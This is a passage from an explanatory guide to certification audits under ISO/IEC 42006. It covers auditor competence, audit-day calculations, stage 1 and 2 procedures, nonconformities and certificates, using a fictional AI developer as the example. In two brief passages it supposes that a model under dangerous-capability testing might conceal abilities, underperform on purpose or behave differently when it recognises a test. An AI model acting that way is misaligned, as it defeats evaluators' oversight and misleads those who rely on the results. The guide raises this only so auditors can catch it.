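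This requirement is hard to meet in a new field because there are no qualified supervisors at first. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore allows participation in three information security audits to replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after the year of publication. ISO published the standard in 2025, so the transition can last until the end of 2027.

It is unclear whether the substitution applies to the future leader, the supervisor or both. On the most permissive reading, someone could lead an AI audit even if neither they nor the supervisor they trained under had taken part in one. The leader would still need the 24 hours of training and the year of AI-related work. The clause also does not require leaders who qualify this way to gain the missing AI audit experience after 2027.

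Information security auditors are probably the best available substitute. They already know how to test a risk assessment against a statement of applicability, and at Norwick they would quickly ask who can access the unreleased models. But they mostly look for threats to an organisation's information, and an AI system can treat job applicants unfairly even when it works exactly as its owner intended and there is no security breach.

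A certifier may audit a client's security and AI management systems in one visit. Under a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the leader of such a combined audit should know at least one of the standards in depth and be aware of the others. The requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 still apply, but a leader who knows security best may spend more of the visit on security.

### Reviewing the report and deciding on the certificate

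The person who reviews the audit report must have the same knowledge of AI, law, bias, impact assessment and the client's sector as the audit team, and must meet the same five criteria for education and experience.

A note in clause 7.2.2.2 allows the person who then decides on the certificate to have less specialized knowledge, provided that a different employee reviewed the report. It exempts the decision-maker from the criteria on work experience, training, audit experience and current knowledge, leaving only the one on education. If the same person reviews the report and makes the decision, the full criteria apply.

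The note, read on its own, goes further than the rest of the clause supports. Notes in ISO standards explain requirements and cannot cancel them. Other parts of clause 7 require the personnel who review reports and make decisions to know about AI, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires decision-makers to understand the standard and be able to evaluate audit results. The provisions are consistent if the reviewer and the decision-maker work as a team, with the reviewer supplying the technical judgement.

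This division of work is acceptable if the decision-maker cannot easily overrule the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer objects that the team accepted Norwick's bias test without asking how many applicants it covered. A decision-maker who does not understand the objection might grant the certificate anyway, particularly if Norwick is an important customer. To prevent this, the certifier could require decision-makers either to answer technical objections in writing or to send the report back to the team.

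### An audit team for Norwick

Suppose a certifier sends two auditors and a technical expert to Norwick, which has chosen the whole-company scope. Ruth, the lead auditor, worked in information security for ten years, including one year assessing AI products for a bank, and qualified to lead audits through three security audits. Daniel built sales forecasting systems for retailers and has audited quality management. Mei, the technical expert, trains language models at a university and has never conducted an audit. Ruth and Daniel both have the required education, training and audit days.

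| What the audit requires | Rule in ISO/IEC 42006 | Who covers it | What a check of credentials could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ISO/IEC 42001 | Every auditor | Ruth and Daniel | Very little, since training and exam records are good evidence |
| Life cycle of an AI system | Every auditor | Ruth and Daniel | Neither has followed a language model from data selection to release |
| Data quality and bias | Shared | Daniel | He knows sales records but has never examined text that another model filtered |
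| Impact assessment | Shared | Ruth | She has assessed risks to a bank and its customers, but not to the general public |
| Algorithms and machine learning | Shared | Mei, with some help from Daniel | Ruth may not understand Mei's advice well enough to turn it into a finding |
| Tracing serious incidents | Shared | Ruth and Mei | Ruth has traced security breaches, but a harmful answer may have no single faulty step behind it |
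| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Not mentioned by name | Perhaps Mei | She trains models and may never have tested one for dangerous abilities |

The last row shows the most serious gap. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Suppose Norwick's records show that an unreleased model failed most of its hacking tests, and that a manager signed the results and gave more employees access, as the procedure required.

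Ruth and Daniel could confirm all of this and still not know whether the test was any good, because a weak test can produce the same records as a good test of a harmless model. A specialist would ask whether the testers gave the model the same tools and number of attempts that a determined attacker would have. She would also ask whether the model refused tasks it was able to do, or behaved differently because it recognised it was being tested.

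Norwick could find some of these gaps before the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to name the team members, and to describe their backgrounds on request, early enough for the client to object. If the objection is valid, the certifier must change the team. But a company that wants a certificate quickly has little reason to object to auditors who lack expertise.

### Whether auditors' backgrounds affect their findings

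The best evidence on this question comes from factory inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The audits checked whether suppliers followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and found 6.5 violations on average.

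A simple comparison between auditors could mislead if some of them visited worse factories. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory at different times, and adjusted for the year, team size and the number of earlier audits. The company told them that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, with at least one qualified leader on each team. This makes it less likely that the best auditors were sent to the factories with the most problems.

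| Characteristic of the audit team | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| One more course in audit skills for the most highly trained member | 0.14 more |
| A member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| A member with a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| More members trained in a particular certification scheme | No significant difference |

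Experience mattered too, though each additional year added less than the one before. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year, a larger difference than any in the table. The courses that made a difference taught practical skills, such as detecting false payroll records. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of these courses found about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two.

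These results support the emphasis on training and supervised audits in ISO/IEC 42006, and suggest that ten audit days is a low threshold. They provide little evidence about the standard's education requirement, because nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree and the study could only test the effect of education beyond that level.

The findings may not carry over fully to AI. The factory auditors answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether exits were blocked, whereas an AI auditor often has to decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The gender difference may partly reflect the setting, since auditors told the researchers that female factory workers spoke more openly to women. Finding more violations also does not prove greater accuracy, because some teams may have recorded minor problems that others ignored. Audits paid for by the factory or its agent found 8% fewer violations,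 but that has more to do with auditors' independence than their competence.

### Whether different auditors reach the same judgement

If two competent audit teams would reach different conclusions about Norwick, its certificate depends partly on which team audited it. Studies in healthcare have measured this kind of disagreement by giving different assessors the same evidence.

In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 hospital inspectors in England to judge ten short extracts from inspection reports. The inspectors rated each extract on a four-point scale and decided whether it mainly concerned safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. They also used the individual answers to simulate majority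 votes by groups of inspectors.

| Judgement | Individual inspectors | Simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| How good the service was | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Which category the evidence belonged to | 0.34 | 0.55 |

The inspectors agreed more about how good a service was than about which category a problem belonged to. AI auditors might have similar difficulty, because they have to match each nonconformity to a specific requirement. If Norwick releases a model after a poor bias test, one auditor might call it a failure of risk assessment and another a failure of impact assessment or operational control. The auditor's choice would then affect where Norwick looks for the cause.

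Inspectors split almost evenly on how to rate one extract, with 51% choosing "requires improvement" and 48% choosing "good". Professional background explained only a small part of the differences. Boyd and colleagues recommend clear categories, training in how to use them, and discussion among inspectors.

Clearer instructions also appeared to help assessors agree in a study of health apps. Frey, Matei and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 Health App Quality*, had pairs of organisations independently assess 24 apps against the same international specification. After each round, the assessors discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the handbook. Agreement improved in the second round and then stayed about the same. In the final round, it was at least moderate on 55 of 69 questions, but assessors still often disagreed on the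 other 14 after two revisions.

In both studies the assessors worked from the same material, but certification auditors choose which records to read and whom to interview, so they can also disagree because they saw different things. Schröeder, de Vries and Veldkamp (2025), in *Quality management system auditing and ISO 19011*, found that ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the 2018 edition of ISO 19011 name interviews, observation and document review as methods but do not explain how to use them to reach a reliable judgement.

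Evidence from audits of management systems themselves is more limited. For a doctoral thesis, Kuceja examined five cases of quality certification and interviewed the auditors. Schröeder and colleagues report that these auditors did not always refer to the standard when reaching conclusions or verify evidence methodically before accepting it. Simons (2016) questioned participants in several rounds and found that they also varied in how they graded findings. Five cases are too few to show how common such lapses are, but they occurred even though the auditors were applying a far older standard than ISO/IEC 42001.

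### How certifiers test competence

A certifier must test auditors before relying on them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to watch each new auditor conduct an audit. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to show how the auditor acquired the necessary knowledge, using recognised qualifications in AI management systems and up-to-date training records as evidence. Where applicable, the certifier must also show the auditor's registration, relevant courses and AI audits witnessed by another competent AI auditor.

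An evaluator can watch an audit to see whether the auditor asks good questions and checks the answers. This is less useful if the evaluator knows no more about AI than the auditor, since neither will notice what the auditor failed to ask. Auditors may also take more care when they know someone is assessing them.

Certifiers must keep monitoring auditors through on-site observation, reviews of their reports and feedback from clients or the market. They use the results to decide how often to observe each auditor. They should interpret client feedback carefully, because a client may be satisfied with an auditor who missed a problem.

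Certifiers could also borrow a method from the healthcare studies and give several auditors the same file from a fictional company, with a few weaknesses planted in it. Comparing the auditors' findings would show what they missed and how much they disagreed, without taking up a client's time.

Auditors can also obtain a personal certificate, which covers their own competence rather than their employer's. ISO/IEC 17024 is the standard for bodies that certify people. TRECCERT, one such body, announced that ANAB had accredited its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, the first accreditation of its kind. ANAB checks whether the exam reflects the job, whether it is secure and reliable, and whether certificate holders must keep their knowledge current. Candidates take the programme online under remote supervision, at a standard price of €699.

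PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers a similar qualification, which follows the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024. A new edition came out in March 2026, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Workshop*. Its changes include new rules on the use of AI in certifying people, as described in European Accreditation's *Publication of the new International Standards*. The *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Policy* (2026) of IAS, another accreditation body, sets a deadline of 27 March 2029 for assessing the certifiers it accredits against the new edition. Until then, employers may see personal certificates issued under either edition.

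A personal certificate is useful evidence that an auditor knows the standard, but it covers only part of what clause 7 requires. The *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap* from GSDC, which sells such certificates, says readers can complete each of its five steps in "weeks, not years", but the work experience required by clause 7 takes at least four years. The clause also requires "recognized" qualifications without saying who must recognise them, so the certifier has to judge what each one is worth.

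### General auditors with experts, or AI specialists

The argument for general auditors is that the certificate covers a management system, so most of the evidence at Norwick will be approvals, internal audits, complaints and records of decisions. An experienced auditor can examine these without knowing how to train a model. The mistakes Kuceja observed were in ordinary audit work, and more technical knowledge might not have prevented them. In the factory study, practical audit training made a measurable difference, but a graduate degree did not. An expert can also bring newer knowledge of AI than a full-time auditor is likely to have.

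The argument for specialists is that auditors have to notice problems before they can ask an expert about them. Schröeder and colleagues point out that auditors can't directly observe that something is missing and can only infer it from knowing what ought to be there. This matters because ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit to establish that the client has identified the controls it needs. If Norwick's risk assessment omits the danger that a model could conceal an ability during testing, the records may look complete to an auditor who has never heard of the problem.

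An auditor's specialist knowledge is more valuable when records are poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they move quickly between projects. A specialist can reconstruct more from an incomplete record and is less likely to accept a vague explanation.

However, Verma and colleagues also observe that AI auditing lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of older fields such as financial auditing. Two specialists could therefore disagree about whether Norwick's tests were adequate and have no accepted way to settle it. The hospital study is only a limited guide here, because it found that professional background made little difference to how inspectors rated evidence already written down, but did not test who would have found that evidence.

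How much AI expertise the auditors themselves need depends on the client. For a software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, general auditors with sound basic knowledge of AI should usually be enough, with an expert to examine the bias tests. Norwick trains its own models and uses them to help build their successors, so at least one of its auditors should have trained or evaluated language models. That knowledge is most useful to the person who chooses what to examine and writes the findings. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to appoint such an auditor but does not clearly require it.

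A certifier without such an auditor could train its technical expert to audit. If Mei has the necessary education and work experience, she still needs 24 hours of training, ten supervised audit days and a successful observed audit. She could probably finish these in about a year, depending on when suitable audits took place. Ruth would need much longer to learn how to train and test a language model.

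## Setting audit time and running the audit

Even a well-chosen audit team will miss problems if it has too little time. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires certifiers to calculate audit time with the method in its Annex A, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to record the result and their reasons for it. The unit is the audit day, which is one auditor's working day, so two auditors who spend five working days with a client use ten audit days.

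### How headcount and roles set the time

The calculation starts with the number of people who work on the client's AI systems and the roles the client holds. Sensiba gives these figures, in audit days, for clients with up to 175 such people:

| People counted | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
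| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 11 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Sensiba attributes the figures to ISO/IEC 42006, but a client should still compare its quotation with Annex A. The annex should be the same everywhere. In Japan, for example, the accreditation body ISMS-AC adopts it without changes in its criteria for certifiers, *ＡＩＭＳ認証機関認定基準及び指針* (2025).

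Norwick has 150 people and is both a producer and a provider, so it needs 17.5 audit days. A ten-person company with several roles needs 6.5 days, so Norwick gets less than three times as much auditing for fifteen times as many people. This is reasonable up to a point, because a hundred engineers may all follow the same release procedure.

The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), counts people towards audit time if they are under the organisation's control and take part in the AI life cycle. The rule for information security certification is broader and potentially counts everyone who uses the management system, according to European Accreditation's *Question 35.3 ISO 27001 ISMS calculation of audit time* (2018). Sensiba's advice for AI falls between the two. Its clients are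 told to include data scientists, product managers, risk and compliance staff, and the IT and security teams that support the management system. Contractors and part-time workers count according to their hours.

Small differences in the count can change the audit time near the edge of a band. Suppose Norwick's business division has 40 people and pays twelve half-time contractors to rate the model's answers. Including them raises the count to 46, which adds one day for a provider and 1.5 days for a client with several roles.

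Headcount is also a poor basis for setting audit time when software takes over people's work. If Norwick's unreleased models replaced 30 of its 150 people, the base time would fall from 17.5 days to 16, although the auditors would then have to find out who checks the models' output.

### The incentive to declare less

If Norwick chooses the business-service scope and counts only the 40 people in that division, the audit takes 11.5 days with several roles. If the division also describes itself only as a provider, the audit takes 6 days, which is 11.5 fewer than the original 17.5. Leaving out 110 people accounts for 6 of the days saved. The remaining 40 people's work has not changed, but describing it differently saves the other 5.5 days.

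Sensiba allows an organisation with several roles to base its estimate on the role with the higher value, which for 40 people is the producer's 8.5 days. Norwick could therefore receive quotations of 6, 8.5 and 11.5 days for the same division.

The lowest figure is hard to defend if the division also does development work, such as writing the model's standing instructions. But a certifier that insists on 11.5 days may lose the contract to one that accepts 6. Certifiers could protect themselves by asking for job descriptions before quoting.

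A shorter audit isn't always shallower. With 11.5 days for 40 people, the auditors would have more than twice as much time per person as in the whole-company audit. But they would no longer examine some of the company's work, most importantly the training of the model.

### Adjusting the base time

The certifier then adjusts the base time for the client. NSAI, Ireland's standards body and also a certifier, considers whether the client works in a regulated sector, how complex its AI systems are, whether their uses are sensitive or high-risk, and how much it depends on third parties. It scores these factors, converts the scores into percentages and explains the calculation to the client. Norwick should expect an increase, since its customers use the model to screen job applicants and summarise medical notes. Even a 50% increase would lengthen the six-day audit to only nine days.

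Reductions in audit time are easier to abuse. European Accreditation (2024) published a question about audits of IT service management, where the rules cap reductions at 30%. One certifier had built a calculation tool that reached the cap in 95% of cases. In the example, the client earned reductions of 70 percentage points for factors such as an earlier certificate and a combined audit. Complex business processes added back 10 points, leaving a 60% reduction, which the tool limited to 30%. Complexity would have had to add more than another 30 points to lengthen the audit.

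European Accreditation replied that the cap was intended to keep the combined reductions from compromising the audit. If a tool nearly always reaches the cap, the cap becomes a standard reduction. The same reduction would cut Norwick's 17.5 days to about 12.

ISO/IEC 42006 also restricts some other ways of shortening an audit. A certifier cannot use a preparatory visit to justify reducing audit time. It may combine the AI audit with an information security audit, but only if this doesn't lower the quality of the audit and the report clearly identifies everything important to the AI management system. It must also schedule extra time, outside the normal calculation, if it needs to evaluate the client's response to a nonconformity.

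Certifiers can borrow further rules from IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023), which is binding only for those three fields, though others can use its definitions. An audit day is normally eight hours, and a certifier cannot reduce the number of days by planning longer ones. The time between the opening and closing meetings should typically be at least 80% of total audit time. At Norwick that would be at least 14 days, leaving up to 3.5 for planning, reading documents and writing the report.

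In those older fields, surveillance conventionally takes about a third of the initial audit time each year, and recertification about two thirds. ISO/IEC 42006 has its own provisions for both in Annex A. If the older fractions applied, Norwick would have about six audit days in each surveillance year and 11.5 for recertification.

### Whether experts' time counts

ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 appear to conflict over whether the time of Mei, the technical expert on Norwick's audit team, counts towards the 17.5 days. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes the time of anyone not acting as an auditor, including experts, interpreters and trainees. But ISO/IEC 42006 states that the times in Annex A relate to the on-site activities of "the audit team and potential technical experts".

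If Mei attends for three days and her time counts toward the required 17.5 days, Ruth and Daniel have to supply only 14.5. If it doesn't count, they have to supply all 17.5 and the client pays for 20.5. The certifier cannot just choose the newer rule, because ISO/IEC 42006 applies its own clause on audit time together with the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1. JSA's *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, the Japanese version of ISO/IEC 42006, confirms this.

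The safest course is to have the auditors fill the whole calculated time and to add the expert's days on top, which satisfies both rules. The IAF's guidance supports this, because it describes a day with a lead auditor and an expert as one audit day, and as more effective than a day with the auditor alone. But this is an interpretation, and certifiers may differ in practice. NSAI's public description of its calculation does not cover whether an expert's days count toward the audit time. A client comparing two quotations should ask whether each certifier counts them, because that may be why one is cheaper.

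### Stage 1: the design of the system

LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, a certifier's guide for its clients, describes stage 1 as a visit that usually lasts two days. The auditor reads the documents, talks to top management about the business, confirms the organisation's AI role and checks the interfaces with work outside the scope. The auditor also reviews how the client handles regional and legal requirements, which helps determine what to examine in stage 2.

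In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) describes similar timing from his work as an auditor at Schellman, with stage 1 taking one or two days and stage 2 taking one to three weeks. Norwick's audit fits this range. If Ruth and Daniel each spend two days on stage 1, they have 13.5 audit days left for stage 2, or less than seven working days each, including time to write the report.

Stage 1 ends with a written report, which the certifier must review before proceeding to stage 2. At LRQA, the reviewer is independent, though ISO/IEC 42006 mentions independent review only as one possible safeguard. The report identifies for the client anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. Suppose Ruth finds that Norwick's internal audits have covered the API team but not the research team. LRQA expects at least one internal audit and one management review to have covered the scope by stage 2, so Norwick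 would need to audit the research team before then.

The certifier has to allow for such work when it sets the date for stage 2. If Norwick reorganises its research team in the meantime, the certifier must consider repeating some or all of stage 1. It can also postpone or cancel stage 2.

### Stage 2: following one control

In stage 2, auditors learn most by using interviews, observation and records together on the same control.

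Under Norwick's written release rule, nobody may give customers a new version of the model until its test results meet limits set in advance, the impact assessment covers its intended uses, and the head of safety has signed an approval. Ruth and Daniel could follow this control as shown below.

| Evidence | What the auditors do | What they might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and SoA | Check that the control applies and who may approve a release | Nobody has authority to refuse |
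| Deployment log | Obtain a list of every version that reached customers | A release that bypassed approval |
| Approval records | Compare the test results, limits and signature with the time of release | An approval signed afterwards, or limits changed to fit the results |
| Interviews | Ask the head of safety about a release she delayed or refused | She signs whatever reaches her |
| Observation | Watch an engineer try to deploy an unapproved version on a test server | The software allows it |
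| Complaints | Look for problems that customers reported after a release | The tests left out a common use |

The auditors start with Norwick's deployment log and look for a signed approval for each release, because the log doesn't depend on the approval control they are testing. If they started with the folder of signed approvals, they would miss any release that skipped approval, since it would have left nothing in the folder.

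Suppose the log contains twelve releases from the past year. Ruth and Daniel choose four, including one that Norwick rushed out on a Friday evening to fix a faulty filter. The head of safety signed the approval for that release the following Monday. She says in her interview that she agreed by telephone, and the engineer remembers the call. But the procedure does not provide for approval by telephone, and nobody ran the bias test before the release.

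LRQA calls part of this work "functional testing": auditors test committees, controls, risk assessments, reporting and complaint handling on a representative sample, taking into account how many AI products the client sells or how many people use them. The term could mislead, because an LRQA auditor might test whether Norwick's release committee works but would not question the model to see how well it answers.

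If the auditors find an immediate and significant danger, the lead auditor must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. For instance, Ruth might discover that an unreleased model can change customers' records on the live service. She and the certifier could then change the audit plan or stop the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require them to tell the affected customers, and its confidentiality rules generally prevent them from doing so unless Norwick consents or the law requires it.

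### Sampling and remote auditing

Auditors examine only a sample of the client's records, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the sampling to be "appropriate" without setting a size. Small samples can easily miss problems. If two of Norwick's twelve releases had skipped approval and the auditors picked four at random, they would have a 42% chance of missing both. If they picked eight, the chance would fall to 9%.

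Norwick makes so few releases that the auditors could compare the dates of all twelve in an hour or two, and then study a few in depth. They have to sample customer complaints, which might number in the thousands. They should choose the cases themselves and include some where a failure is more likely, such as urgent releases or complaints about health.

The certifier must remind the client of this uncertainty at the closing meeting and in the report.

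A certifier may visit a sample of the client's sites only if all the sites do the same kind of work. For example, it could visit some of ten similar customer support offices, but it could not assume that Norwick's research laboratory was as well run as its sales office after visiting only the latter.

Much of the evidence at an AI company is on computers, so auditors can examine it remotely. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this if the certifier first analyses the risks, taking into account the client's sector and scope, the type of audit, the available equipment, and the experience of the people involved. The certifier must not audit remotely if the risks to the audit's effectiveness are unacceptable. The audit plan and report must identify any remote work.

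A video call may work as well as a visit for checking the deployment log, provided that Ruth tells the engineer what to search for and sees the whole result. Interviews are harder to do remotely, because a manager could sit off camera and the auditors can't talk to people they happen to meet on site. Norwick's audit could reasonably combine remote review of records with several days on site.

### When the client withholds evidence

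A client must arrange access to the records, areas and people the auditors need, but it may want to withhold some material to protect trade secrets or personal data. Whether the certifier can do without that material depends on which control it is evidence for.

Norwick could probably withhold most of its source code. The auditors need to know who reviewed a change and whether the required tests ran, and they can usually learn this from the change history without reading the code. They may need to see the small part of the deployment software that blocks unapproved versions, or watch it work.

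Raw training data is more difficult because it may contain personal information and nobody could read all of it in a few days. Records of where the data came from, how Norwick filtered it and what checks found will often be enough. But if a customer has complained of bias and Norwick blames a particular set of data, the auditors may have to examine a sample of it on Norwick's premises.

Norwick can't reasonably withhold all its test results, because its release rule depends on whether they met the limits. Without them, the auditors could confirm only that someone signed a form. Norwick could hide the test questions, show the results on its own screen and forbid copies. If Norwick refused even that, the certifier should conclude that it can't audit the release control, and the audit must not go ahead until Norwick grants suitable access. In any case, the two sides have to agree on safeguards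 for sensitive information.

A client might also agree to show something and then refuse during stage 2. If the auditors can no longer achieve the audit's objectives, the lead auditor must report this and work out with the client and the certifier what to do. They might change the plan, narrow the scope or end the audit. Narrowing the scope would be a poor choice if it removed the release process, because the certifier has to include every significant process.

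### Nonconformities and the decision

The Friday release broke Norwick's own procedure, so Ruth and Daniel must record a nonconformity and describe the evidence. They cannot call it an "opportunity for improvement", a term reserved for suggestions about work that already meets the standard. They must also leave Norwick to find the cause.

LRQA treats a nonconformity as major if part of the management system is missing or has failed, or if the evidence raises significant doubt that the client can meet its objectives, legal duties or other requirements. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet had a significant effect but needs attention. One urgent release with a late signature and a missing test would probably be minor. If three of the four sampled releases had gone out without approval, the control would not be working, and the finding should be major.

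Between these cases, auditors have to use judgement. One missed test could justify a major finding if the model then rejected qualified job applicants for months. Auditors should also ask why the test was missed, because a single mistake by a tired engineer is less serious than software that lets anyone release a model at any time.

The client has to provide both a correction, which repairs the immediate problem, and corrective action, which removes its cause. For Norwick, the correction would be to run the missing bias test and withdraw the model version if the version failed. The corrective action might be a formal emergency procedure and software that blocks the deployment of any model without an approval. Reminding engineers to follow the rule would be easier, but would do little if the cause was that the head of safety had no deputy at weekends.

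If Norwick disagrees with a finding, it can discuss the evidence with the auditors. The auditors must record any unresolved dispute and refer it to the certifier. Before the separate decision on the certificate, the certifier only has to accept Norwick's plan for addressing a minor nonconformity, but for a major one it must check that Norwick has carried out the correction and corrective action. In that case, LRQA delays its approval and conducts a follow-up audit.

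The certifier has six months from the last day of stage 2 to verify the response to a major nonconformity. If it misses this deadline, it must repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

Six months is long enough to test a new release procedure at a company that releases a model every month, but it may be too short to test a new training procedure if Norwick trains one large model a year. The certifier could confirm that Norwick had written the procedure, trained its staff and changed its software, but would have no completed training run to show that the changes worked. It would have to decide whether a smaller run was enough evidence, and should examine the next large run at a surveillance audit.

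At recertification, the client must correct major nonconformities, and the certifier must verify the corrections, before the old certificate expires. If they miss that date, the certifier can restore the certificate within six months once the remaining work is complete. After six months, it must conduct at least another stage 2 audit.

### What commonly goes wrong

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to keep confidential nearly everything they learn about a client, so outsiders seldom see audit findings. Auditors' advice to clients gives some idea of the problems audits find, but not of how often they occur.

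Sensiba warns about several mistakes in preparation. Some clients leave out support teams such as IT, personnel and legal staff, or underestimate the role of outside suppliers. Others count people whose work has no effect on the management system. Some include every AI function without setting priorities, or overlook essential risks. Clients also neglect records, such as logs of how they acquired data and where it came from.

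The missing data logs are probably the hardest of these to fix. Norwick can add a forgotten team to its headcount in an afternoon, but if nobody recorded where the data came from when Norwick trained last year's model, its staff may be unable to work it out now. A log written just before the audit would be weak evidence. In that case, Norwick could only admit the gap, assess the resulting risk and keep proper records for the next model.

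Sigman's signs of a client's readiness suggest similar weaknesses. He advises organisations to delay the audit until their policies and risk management are in operation, they have completed internal audits and dealt with the findings, and they can retrieve evidence easily. A company that buys template policies a month before the audit would not meet most of these conditions.

### Surveillance when models change often

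After the first surveillance audit, one is required each calendar year, not every twelve months, so two audits can be well over a year apart. A company certified in June 2027 could have surveillance audits in January 2028 and early June 2029. If it released a model every three months, five or six would reach customers between those audits.

Surveillance audits are also short. Sigman says they concentrate on a sample of the controls and on clauses 8 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, which cover operation, evaluation and improvement. The auditors have six days to cover all the required topics, including how Norwick uses the certificate in its advertising, so they might have time to follow only one or two releases from start to finish.

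Between visits, the certifier depends on the client to report changes that may affect whether the management system still meets the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are changes in ownership, key managers or technical staff, sites, the scope of operations, and major processes. A new AI model is not among these examples, so Norwick has to consider what each release changes.

| Change at Norwick | Should it tell the certifier at once? |
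|---|---|
| A new version with the same uses, tested and approved under the existing procedure | Usually not; auditors can sample it at the next visit |
| The model can now operate software on customers' computers | Yes, because the scope of operations and the risks have changed |
| The head of safety leaves and nobody replaces her | Yes, because she decides on releases |
| An AI model takes over the review of test results from staff | Yes, because a major process has changed |
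| The number of people in AI roles grows from 150 to 200 | Yes at LRQA, which asks clients to apply for a change when headcount alters significantly |
| A released model causes serious harm despite passing every test | Yes, if the case casts doubt on the tests or the approval process |

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier decides case by case whether a report leads to a special audit. It may audit at short notice, or without notice, to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. It has to tell clients in advance the conditions under which it might do this.

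A special audit of Norwick would be reasonable if the model began operating customers' computers, since the earlier tests and impact assessment did not cover that. If Norwick replaced its head of safety, the certifier might only need to telephone and check the new manager's qualifications. After a serious incident, the certifier should at least ask for Norwick's investigation. If the investigation showed that staff had bypassed the release control, waiting for the annual visit would be hard to justify.

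Some certifiers visit more often than the minimum. LRQA normally conducts surveillance every six months and follows up a major nonconformity with a special visit, usually within three months. At an ordinary surveillance audit, a certifier may keep the certificate in force on the lead auditor's positive conclusion, without a separate decision, but a major nonconformity requires a review by someone outside the audit team.

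Annual audits may be enough, because the release process may stay the same through several models and frequent releases give auditors more evidence that it works. This argument is weaker when a new model can do things its predecessor could not. Norwick could follow the same procedure perfectly with tests that miss the new abilities, and no auditor would look at those tests for months.

Certifiers can reduce this delay without visiting after every release. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows them to request documents and make enquiries between audits. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to adapt surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify their plan. Norwick's contract could require it to send the approval record and a short description of new abilities within a week of each release. Daniel could read these in an hour or two and ask for a special audit if the tests no longer matched what the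 model could do.

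## Reading a certificate and contesting it

If Norwick passes its audit, its customers will see a certificate of perhaps two pages. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets most of its contents. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the statement of applicability (SoA), an authorised person's signature, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services.

### The fields on a certificate

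A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a real example. The certifier A-LIGN issued it to Automation Anywhere, which sells automation software.

| Field | Automation Anywhere's certificate | What a reader should check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Automation Anywhere, Inc. | Whether this is the company named in the contract |
| Scope | All AI-based automation products delivered to customers, including features that use its own models or other companies' models | Which activities it names, as well as which products |
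| Roles | AI provider and AI user | Whether they match the work in the scope |
| Site | Headquarters in San Jose, California | Whether important teams work elsewhere |
| SoA | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | Whether the company supplies the same version |
| Dates | Certified and issued on 21 October 2025; expires on 21 October 2028 | Whether the certificate is still in force |
| Identification | AIMS-AU-102125, version 1.0 | Whether a later version has replaced it |
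| Certifier | A-LIGN Compliance and Security, Inc. | Whether its accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001 |

The scope includes "custom homegrown models", and the teams at the site include development and data science, but the certificate does not name the role of AI producer, which covers development. There may be a good reason for this, but a customer that relies on those models should ask for the SoA and check whether the controls on development apply.

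The scope covers products delivered to customers, so it does not clearly include AI tools that only the company's own staff use. The certificate also lists senior management, legal, procurement and some other teams as "restricted inclusions" without defining the restriction.

An early certification date does not prove that a company has held its certificate continuously. After a lapse, a certifier may keep the original date on the new certificate if it also shows the current cycle's dates, the previous cycle's expiry date and the date of the recertification audit.

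Small errors are not evidence of forgery. A-LIGN's certificate cites "ISO/IEC 170201-1", an obvious misprint for ISO/IEC 17021-1.

### Checking that a certificate is valid and accredited

A copy of a certificate on a company's website may be out of date, so a reader should check it with the certifier. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces it, a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid. It must also give the client's name, the standard, the scope, and the city and country. It can limit access in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

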